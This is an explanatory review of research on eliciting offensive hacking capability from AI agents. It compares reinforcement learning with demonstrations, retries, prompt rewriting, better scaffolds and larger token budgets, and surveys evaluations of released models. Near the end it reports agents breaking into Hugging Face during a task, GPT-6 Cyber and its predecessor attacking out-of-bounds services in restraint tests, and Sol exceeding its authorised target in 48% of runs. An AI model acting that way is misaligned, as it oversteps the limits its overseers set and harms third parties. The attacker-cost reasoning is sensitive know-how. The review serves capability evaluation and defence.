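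Earlier training also complicates the comparison. Yang and colleagues describe how the developers of the Qwen series applied GRPO to their large models and then distilled the reasoning into smaller ones. The studies that used only SFT therefore started from models that had already benefited from RL, either directly or through a teacher model. They show that an outsider may not need to run RL, but they don't show that the same abilities could have emerged without any RL.

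### When the teacher is strong

Normann and colleagues come closest to testing whether RL still helps after SFT on a strong teacher's demonstrations. Their teacher succeeded in 99% of runs, and the student fine-tuned on 2,000 demonstrations succeeded in 79%. RL then closed 14 of the remaining 20 points. They did not test whether 20,000 demonstrations would have closed the gap as well. Performance in CTF-Dojo improved steadily with more data, which suggests that extra demonstrations would help. But Normann and colleagues had already trained for ten passes over theirs, and copying a teacher gives a student little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

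Small models do not always learn more from stronger teachers. Li and colleagues found that models with fewer than about 300 billion parameters learned well from detailed reasoning but not from the terse reasoning of some stronger models. The smaller models copied the short form but could not do the steps it left out. Full reasoning also had an advantage in the privilege-escalation experiment. These results suggest that RL could still help, because it lets the model practise with its own reasoning.

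The container scenario would be a good test of the opposite possibility, that demonstrations can teach a skill that RL cannot. The teacher failed only one of its 120 benchmark runs, so it succeeded on that scenario at least nine times out of ten. A few of its transcripts on similar practice computers might have taught the student what RL on other weaknesses did not. Normann and colleagues could not test this because they withheld that whole type of weakness from training to measure transfer.

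The question has limited practical importance for small open models, because an attacker can often use a stronger open model instead. Three larger open models scored between 70.7% and 82.9% on CyberGym without the new training, when run in the same software that Li and colleagues used for their own. Evaluators of the most capable models face a harder problem because they have no stronger model to provide demonstrations. They could use CTF-Dojo's method of giving the model published solutions as hints, keeping its successful runs, and fine-tuning it on them with the hints removed. None of these studies used a model as its own teacher in this way, so they do not show how much of RL's advantage would remain.

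## Hacking experiments without reinforcement learning: more attempts, longer runs and better prompts

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) at Princeton trained a hacking agent on its own successes, without giving it published solutions as hints. They compared this self-training with four methods that don't change the model's weights, and gave each method the same small amount of computing.

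### Five methods on one budget

The agent combined Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model, with an existing scaffold for CTFs. The main test was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high school students. Wei and colleagues dropped ten tasks that nobody could solve any more, kept 54 for practice and used 36 for testing. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the agent solved 58% of the test tasks on average.

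They imagined an attacker with 8 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, at a total cost of less than $36. The attacker had no stronger model, human advice or published solutions, so the agent could improve only by using its own attempts and the check of whether it had found the correct flag.

| Method | What changes | What 8 GPU-hours allow |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing, the agent starts afresh | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
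| More rounds | The length of each attempt | Up to 5 attempts of 50 rounds |
| Prompt rewriting | The task prompt, after each failure | Up to 15 attempts |
| Self-training | The model's weights | One round of fine-tuning, then up to 3 attempts |
| Workflow redesign | The scaffold | A few redesigns, then up to 3 attempts |

The best result was a score above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40% over the baseline. Part of that gain comes from the difference in scoring, because the baseline allows one attempt and the improved score counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the gain, and prompt rewriting ranked first.

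In prompt rewriting, the model reads the transcript of its latest failure and its earlier advice to itself. It then names one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try, and the next attempt starts with that advice in the prompt. The budget allowed fewer than half as many attempts as it did with plain retrying, but they were better directed. Unlike GRPO, the method can also use tasks on which every attempt has failed, because the model reads the transcripts.

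Plain retrying and longer attempts also raised scores on two harder sets of challenges, with diminishing returns. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work that describes the effect of retries with a curve of the form

$$\text{pass@}k\approx e^{-a k^{-b}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. If $b$ were 0.5, an agent that starts at 58% would reach 84% with ten attempts and 95% with a hundred. The curve always tends to 100%, as does the one behind OpenAI's estimate of 367 attempts for gpt-oss, so neither can reveal tasks that an agent would never solve. Longer attempts stopped helping at 40 rounds. The agent often got stuck issuing the same command over and over, and long transcripts could fill its context.

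The ranking is less certain than the overall gain. Each of the 36 test tasks counts for almost three percentage points, and the confidence intervals cover variation between attempts but not between sets of tasks. Wei and colleagues tested prompt rewriting only on InterCode, where many tasks are so easy that the agent may need only a hint about its last mistake.

### Self-training on 33 successful runs

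For self-training, Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on the 54 practice tasks and kept its 33 successful runs. They split these into 181 examples, each with a prompt and the agent's response. After five training passes over these examples, the model beat the original on the test tasks across the range of numbers of attempts they measured.

Ten passes of SFT on the model's own successes made it better at single attempts on the practice tasks but reduced the variety of its solutions, and its pass@k at high k fell on both the practice and test tasks. RL often has the same side effect in mathematics, but this result shows that the loss of variety is not specific to RL.

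Collecting the runs, fine-tuning the model and evaluating it took 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours. That made self-training a poor choice for a single set of 36 tasks, but an attacker would need to train the model only once and could reuse it on later tasks.

Wei and colleagues did not test RL and mention it only as something a more sophisticated attacker might add. RL would probably have exceeded their budget. The RL stage that Normann and colleagues ran on privilege escalation took about 11.5 hours on four H100s, or 46 GPU-hours, for a model an eighth of the size. At the rate in the table, 46 GPU-hours would be enough for about 190 attempts per task with the larger model. The study by Wei and colleagues therefore shows how much an attacker can gain for very little money, but not what RL would have added at a higher budget.

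### Targets that an attacker can reset

An attacker can retry freely only if a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged. Wei and colleagues call such targets non-stateful. Examples are a program that the attacker is analysing on their own computer and a stolen hash that they are testing passwords against. A stateful target retains the effects of earlier attempts. For example, a login page may lock an account after several failures, and a company that notices an intrusion may block the intruder's address. The attacker gets one real attempt on a stateful target, so Wei and colleagues measure success by pass@1.

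This difference can matter more than the choice of method. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts and RL would raise its success rate to 50%. With 50 attempts at a resettable target, the untrained agent has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, so training adds at most eight percentage points. With one attempt, training raises the chance from 5% to 50%. An evaluator who reports only pass@50 would miss most of what RL could do for an attacker facing a live network.

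An attacker also can't use prompt rewriting on a stateful target, because it needs repeated failures on the same task. The attacker can still allow a longer attempt, redesign the workflow or train the model beforehand. Wei and colleagues suggest that an attacker might first gather information about the target and build a copy to practise on. If the copy is good enough, repeated sampling becomes useful again, because the agent can search for a working attack on the copy and then use it once on the real system. A widely sold program is much easier to copy than a company's internal network.

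Some attackers also don't care which organisation they break into. A criminal who tries a thousand companies once each, with a 1% chance of success each time, can expect to break into ten of them, even if none allows a second attempt. Repeated sampling is a poor substitute for training mainly when the attacker wants one particular target, cannot copy it and must avoid detection.

### Better tools and prompts

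Retrying is also inefficient if the scaffold causes most of the failures. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, showed this on 85 InterCode tasks in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). In a set-up close to the benchmark's original one, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks with one attempt and 43 with ten.

They then gave the agent its full command history, common security tools, a format that prevented malformed commands, and up to 30 turns instead of 10. They also had it write out its reasoning before each action and make a plan partway through. With five attempts per task, this agent solved 81 of the 85 tasks, or 95%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview wrote the plans in that version. When GPT-4o wrote the plans as well as doing the rest of the work, the agent solved 79 tasks. That was 36 more than GPT-4o had solved before these changes,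 with half as many attempts and no further training.

No single change explains the improvement. Removing the command format reduced the number of tasks solved by eight, returning to 10 turns reduced it by four, and removing either the planning step or the extra tools reduced it by three. Malformed commands and missing tools are failures that METR would call spurious. RL can also fix some of them, as it did for the cryptography model that learned to run its own code. A study that compares RL with a badly equipped base model may therefore credit training with gains that a little work on the scaffold would have produced.

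More elaborate search did not help. Several ordinary attempts worked better than a search in which the agent proposed five possible actions at each step, tried them all and continued from the two that looked best. OpenAI's scaffold for choosing among next actions also had little effect on gpt-oss.

Memorised answers may have inflated the 95%. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though they judged seven of those tasks straightforward. An agent also sometimes submitted the flag of a different task. Memorised flags would also have helped GPT-4o in the original set-up, so they are unlikely to explain most of the increase from 43 tasks to 79. The paper's comparison with Google DeepMind's 29% result is weaker evidence about elicitation because DeepMind tested an older model, Gemini 1.0.

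Turtayev and colleagues cite a similar case at Google, where the Project Zero team redesigned the agent for a Meta benchmark in a project called Naptime. The redesign raised scores from 5% to 100% on one class of memory flaw and from 24% to 76% on a harder one.

Palisade has since tried to improve elicitation by inviting outsiders to do it. It opened two hacking competitions to teams running AI agents, and the AI teams ranked in the top 5% of one and the top 10% of the other. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, the organisers use the term "evals gap" for the difference between what evaluations measure and what AI systems can do. They recommend competitions as a supplement to standard benchmarks. A competition brings in many people with different ideas about what might work, which a single testing team can't easily imitate.

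### Longer runs and larger token budgets

A capable model given a longer run can do about as well as a small model trained on the task. On the privilege-escalation benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2, without any training on the task, succeeded in 52.5% of runs within 20 rounds and 92.5% within 60. The small model that Normann and colleagues trained with SFT and RL reached 93.3% within 20 rounds. With 20 rounds, DeepSeek failed every run on three of the twelve scenarios, so an evaluator who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that it could not solve them.

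Training still gave the small model an advantage in speed. Within five rounds, it succeeded in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, which solved everything when it had 20 rounds. That difference would matter to an attacker who has to finish before anyone notices. Extra rounds helped much less with the trained model's one weakness, the container scenario, which Normann and colleagues had left out of training. There, the model succeeded in two of ten runs within 20 rounds and three of ten within 60.

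Larger tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) show the same effect in frontier models. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular ran its own tasks with up to 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed earlier parts of a run so the model could continue past its context limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

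Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, a gain of 20 points requires 16 times as many tokens. Models released in or after November 2025 made better use of large budgets than older ones, which tended to level off early. Training may therefore help newer models keep making progress, and a short test would miss this. AISI cautions that the pattern may not extend to other fields, since METR's results suggest that it does not hold for all software engineering tasks.

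Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This measure helps to decide when to stop a run. It falls at first as the budget grows, because more runs have time to finish, then rises because the remaining runs have made a fatal mistake or followed a dead end. Past the lowest point, an attacker who can reset the target is better off starting again than continuing. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

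The choice of budget can also hide differences between models. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. At that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and with no limit it also solved the sixth every time. Without the limit, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer estimate how long a task they could handle.

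Progress continued at larger budgets on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. With 100 million tokens per run, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit, so its score is a lower bound on what it can do.

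These ranges had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI could also restore the network after every run. A model that succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 would very probably succeed at least once in ten attempts on a network that can be reset, but on a real network the first failure might prevent any further attempts.

### Steps that larger budgets did not reach

Not every model keeps improving as it uses more tokens. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled, although it also had 100 million tokens. AISI notes that the curve alone doesn't show why. GLM-5.2 may have lacked a specific hacking skill or been unable to sustain a plan over such a long task. It might also have got further with better elicitation, because AISI had not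 tuned its set-up for open models. A skill gap would require training on that kind of step, but a better scaffold might fix a planning problem.

In *EXPLOITBENCH*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, they gave the model the code that had fixed it. An automatic grader recorded how far the model got, from reaching the faulty code to running a program of its own choosing. Each model had three runs of up to 300 turns per flaw. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model's best run reached each level.

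| Model and set-up | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Gained control beyond it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 with coaching | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own scaffold | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox limits the damage a flaw can do. In the standard set-up, none of the eight publicly available models fully exploited any of the flaws, while Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 with the same tools and number of turns.

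Lee and Brumley conclude that the public models lacked the necessary reasoning and that a larger budget would not have helped. Their best evidence is that failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, and many models stalled with turns left. A model that stops early may just tend to give up, so the coaching tested for this by reminding models to submit partial results and telling them to continue if they stopped. It helped GPT-5.5 gain control inside the sandbox on many more flaws, but did not help it beyond that point. OpenAI's own scaffold cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10 and let GPT-5.5 fully succeed on one more flaw, where it had been one step short in the standard set-up.

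They also argue that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own figures don't support this. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview had its first tools inside the sandbox within about 40 turns, could read and write memory there by turn 60, and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200. Even if the number of turns did rise that steeply, that would be a reason to expect more from a larger budget.

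ExploitBench is good evidence that longer runs and encouragement were not enough, but much weaker evidence against repeated sampling. A public model had 123 runs, three for each flaw. Even if none of them succeeds, the average success rate could still be as high as 2.4% at the 95% confidence level, and at that rate a hundred attempts at one flaw would usually produce a success.

Newer models have overcome some of these obstacles. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial systems. A later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

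The sharpest change came on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

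Comparing releases shows that better models can do things that weaker models could not do even with a larger budget. This doesn't establish that RL was responsible, because successive models may differ in size, data and every stage of training.

### When sampling can replace training

For a resettable target with a reliable check, sampling can replace RL if the model has some realistic chance of success. Whether it is also cheaper depends on the number of targets. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, sampling costs $c/p$ per target on average. A training run that costs $T$ and raises the success rate to $p'$ pays for itself after

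$$\frac{T}{c/p-c/p'}$$

targets. Take an attempt that costs $10 and succeeds 1% of the time, so that each target costs $1,000. If a $100,000 training run raised the success rate to 50%, each target would cost $20, and the training would pay for itself after about 102 targets.

The break-even point comes much later when sampling is already cheap. Normann and colleagues estimate that their small model recovers its training cost after about 700 successful escalations when the alternative is Claude Opus 4.7. By the same calculation, it takes about 4,600 when the alternative is DeepSeek V3.2 with a 20-round limit. An attacker with only a few targets therefore has little financial reason to train a model.

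When a target allows only one attempt, an evaluator needs to know how reliable the model could become. Repeated sampling on a practice copy can give a rough forecast of reliability after RL, because RL often turns occasional successes into regular ones, as it did on the privilege-escalation benchmark. The forecast can be too high. In mathematics, single-attempt scores after RL were well below what the base models reached in 256 attempts. The forecast can also be too low if training teaches the model to combine skills, as it did with nested string functions.

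The forecast is least useful when every sample fails. RL that rewards only the final result would then have no successes to reinforce, so it offers no advantage over sampling. A trainer could reward intermediate steps, and ExploitBench's grader already checks 16 of them automatically. Lee and Brumley designed the environments for training as well as testing, but they did not train a model. GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws and got beyond it on two, so RL with partial credit would have some successes to reinforce. Comparing that kind of RL with a few hundred plain attempts at each flaw would directly test whether RL can get a model past a point where sampling stops making progress.

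## What released models and evaluators' practice show

AI companies put their best models through far more RL than an academic group can afford, so the scores of released models might show how much RL adds. The most useful comparisons are between a general model and a specialised version of it, because the two share most of their training and outsiders have sometimes tested both.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the model behind it

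In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-6 Astra with further training for security research. The announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes this training by its aims, which are for the model to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that a researcher sets. OpenAI could have used SFT, RL or both, so the model is evidence about extra training in general, and only indirectly about RL.

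According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, OpenAI says the new model beats Astra on most hacking tasks, but the security company Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. Both could be right, since a model can win on most tasks by small margins. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's set of challenges.

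A small gain in reliability on each step could explain why the difference appeared mainly on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 32 steps in a row about 38% of the time. At 99%, it completes them about 72% of the time. On a task with one or two steps, the same improvement would be hard to detect.

Irregular's finding resembles the result for gpt-oss, where further RL on hacking tasks barely changed a model that had already had a lot of RL. A lack of room to improve explains Astra's result only on some tests, such as ExploitBench, where it scored 100% according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In an earlier test by Irregular, it had failed 140 of 226 challenges. Extra training by the company that built the model, with its own data and software, does not seem to have let it solve most of the remaining challenges.

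Some of that training, however, taught the model restraint. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult assignment and surrounds it with services that are easy to break into but out of bounds. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for the previous specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. A developer preparing a worst-case test would have left out the restraint training and might have got a higher score.

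### What specialised training changed in earlier models

The earlier specialised models differed from their general counterparts most clearly in which requests they refused. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer legitimate security requests and had some additional abilities, such as analysing compiled programs without their source code.

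GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August. OpenAI built it on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Axios reports that in OpenAI's tests, the specialised model responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while Sol responded to 1.5%. A tester who used Sol with its ordinary safeguards would therefore have measured mostly how often it refuses such requests, rather than what it can do.

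OpenAI reports that the training also improved skill, with GPT-5.6-Cyber outperforming Sol on ExploitGym. This benchmark tests whether agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Fewer refusals probably explain little of the difference, because Sol scored 30.3% and so was attempting many of the tasks.

Specialised training did not change OpenAI's official risk rating in either case. OpenAI rated both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High for hacking, and both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical, the highest level. Only the first comparison is informative, because Astra's rating could not have risen any further. The rating rose from High to Critical only with Astra, a new general model.

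### The larger jump between general models

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with Sol on three sets of tasks. FrontierCyber uses real software and devices, without planted flaws or hints about where to look. CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks with several stages, and the Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
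| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, about 12 points more than Sol, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Moving to a new general model brought large gains on several tests, but Irregular found little difference between Astra and its specialised version.

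OpenAI uses a lot of RL, but it attributes Astra to work on pre-training (the initial learning from large amounts of text), RL and alignment together. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Sol is therefore not Astra's base model in the sense used in the experiments, and the comparison cannot show how much of the larger gain came from any one stage of training. Differences in model size or in the software around the model could also have contributed.

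Developers publish little that would help separate these causes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 70 pages, but its section on data and training, which starts on page 6, is less than two pages long. To isolate the effect of RL, an outsider would need scores for the same model just before and just after RL training, with the same tools and number of attempts.

### Claude Mythos Preview

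Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, raises the same difficulty. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding them was less clear.

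If this ability came from general progress in programming and long tasks, other companies' general models should have matched Mythos Preview as they improved in those areas. If it came from special training in hacking, they should have taken some time to catch up. The evidence is mixed. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten runs each are too few to distinguish those rates. GPT-5.5 did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, but Mythos Preview was well ahead on ExploitBench.

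Even knowing whether a model's hacking ability came from special training or from general progress in programming would not show whether RL produced it. The special training could consist of demonstrations rather than RL, and the general progress could come largely from RL on programming tasks with automatic tests. RL can also produce unintended abilities.

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed the Cooling Tower range. AISI reported on that checkpoint just a month after the model's launch (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Comparing checkpoints is closer to a controlled test than comparing separate models, which differ in many more ways, but the scores alone don't show what kind of training took place between the two checkpoints.

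### How far open models trail closed ones

The choice of elicitation method matters most for open-weight models. In mid-2026 AISI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It matched open models to closed models with similar scores and compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has only a few ranges.

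AISI did not fine-tune the open models to find their limits. It says its set-up probably underestimated their capabilities slightly because it did no specific elicitation or optimisation. Each model had five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, occasionally refused, and AISI overcame the refusals by repeating the request.

The estimate therefore applies to models used roughly as released. AISI presents the gap as the time defenders have to prepare before today's most advanced hacking abilities become available without safeguards. To estimate that time, evaluators should elicit as much from the open model as a capable attacker would. Any improvement from further training would shorten that time.

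It is hard to say by how much. "Slightly" is AISI's judgement, and training has had widely varying effects on other open models. SFT on security transcripts raised three Qwen models' scores by 9 to 42 points on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's RL run barely improved gpt-oss. The same gain in points also doesn't always shorten a model's lag by the same number of months. Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier models, so an open model could improve a lot without matching it. But if training did bring GLM-5.2 to Mythos Preview's level, its lag would fall to about two months.

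Repeated sampling could also narrow the gap, because the open models are cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try about 45 times with DeepSeek for the price of one attempt with Opus. If DeepSeek had a 5% chance of solving some harder task on each attempt, 45 attempts would give it about a 90% chance of solving it at least once. The cost ratio could differ on harder tasks, which may take more tokens, but a comparison that gives both models the same number of attempts leaves out DeepSeek's cost advantage.

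Evaluators often test closed models without the safeguards that ordinary users face, as in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but an attacker with an ordinary account gets much less help from it. A weaker open model that complies with every request may be more useful to that attacker than a stronger closed one that refuses nearly all of them.

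### Kimi K3 as a test case

Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appears to trail by more on the hardest attacks. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the model failed to run its own code on the target in all 41 ExploitBench samples, while the models most capable at hacking succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. Forty-one failures are consistent with an average success rate of up to 7% at the 95% confidence level, which would be enough for an attacker who could retry freely.

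The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude, those answers would have included few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. Kimi K3 could then match leading models on ordinary benchmarks without learning their more advanced hacking skills. This is a hypothesis, and a general lack of ability could produce the same scores.

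If the hypothesis is correct, Kimi K3 has strong general abilities but little practice at hacking. An attacker could supply that practice with RL, starting from partial successes on tasks like ExploitBench's. A plain test could therefore understate Kimi K3's potential by much more than a plain test of gpt-oss did, and an evaluator could learn more by training Kimi K3 than by training a model that has already had heavy RL on similar tasks.

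### What the guidance asks for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the common structure of AI companies' safety frameworks. A company sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. Every member of the Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that treats advanced hacking as a key risk. An ability that the tests miss will not trigger any safeguard, so these frameworks depend on thorough tests.

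An evaluator can meet METR's 2024 guidelines with prompting and scaffolding alone by counting a failure as a success if a little training data would have fixed it. This is reasonable when the model failed because of a malformed command, but much less reliable when it lacked a skill, because a transcript cannot show whether a thousand practice runs would have taught it that skill.

Google DeepMind sets a higher standard, which is to match a motivated bad actor, and it includes fine-tuning. Whether evaluators need RL to meet that standard depends on the attacker they have in mind. The attacker in the Princeton study could do little more than rewrite prompts and retry, while the one in OpenAI's study could run RL. For open releases, the 2026 open-weight risk framework goes further and treats adversarial fine-tuning as necessary.

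The effort required also depends on whether a model seems to be above or below a threshold. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. Worst-case training could not have weakened that conclusion, since trying harder to draw out dangerous capabilities does not make a model safer. Such training matters when a model seems safe in ordinary tests and a developer wants to rely on that result.

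### Why evaluators may stop short of training

Cost is one reason. AISI estimated that a run on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten runs cost about $460. Muzsai and colleagues used about 8,000 rollouts to train a small model on cryptography puzzles. The same number of full-length runs on The Last Ones would cost about $370,000 with GLM-5.2 at that price, not counting the cost of updating the weights. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 per run, they would cost about $9,500, but that model got less far, so it would have fewer successes to learn from.

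Large models also need a lot of hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of the model on the company's own servers and gives its size as 750 billion parameters. Updating every weight with a standard optimiser takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 12 terabytes for this model. That would fill 150 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Normann and colleagues used four H100s to run RL on their 4-billion-parameter model. Training a small set of added weights would require much less memory, but the rollouts would still take a lot of computation.

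For a closed model, an outside evaluator also needs the developer's help. Developers can provide some of the benefits of fine-tuning without handing over the weights. For example, OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, the version that refused fewer security requests. Such access largely removes the need to train the model not to refuse, but it doesn't let evaluators find out what RL on their own tasks would add.

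Suitable practice tasks may be the scarcest resource. Evaluators can check whether a model has reached a goal on FrontierCyber, so in principle they could reward it for doing so. But FrontierCyber has 226 challenges, fewer than the 264 that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss, and evaluators who trained a model on them would need others to test it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that other hacking tests that models have not yet saturated often rely on documented flaws and public solutions. Those tests are easier to turn into training tasks, but a model may already have seen the answers.

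*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes building more such environments. It argues that defenders should move from agents with fixed workflows to trained ones, keep the offensive agents inside audited cyber ranges, and distil their findings into agents that can only defend. These environments would also let evaluators compare RL with other methods on realistic tasks, but attackers could train on them too if they became public.

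Training hacking agents also risks accidents. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards. The test was designed to elicit this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary training would probably be lower. But an RL run gives an agent thousands of chances to break out of its environment, compared with ten in an evaluation of ten runs. An evaluator without secure isolation therefore has good reason to leave this kind of training to the developer.
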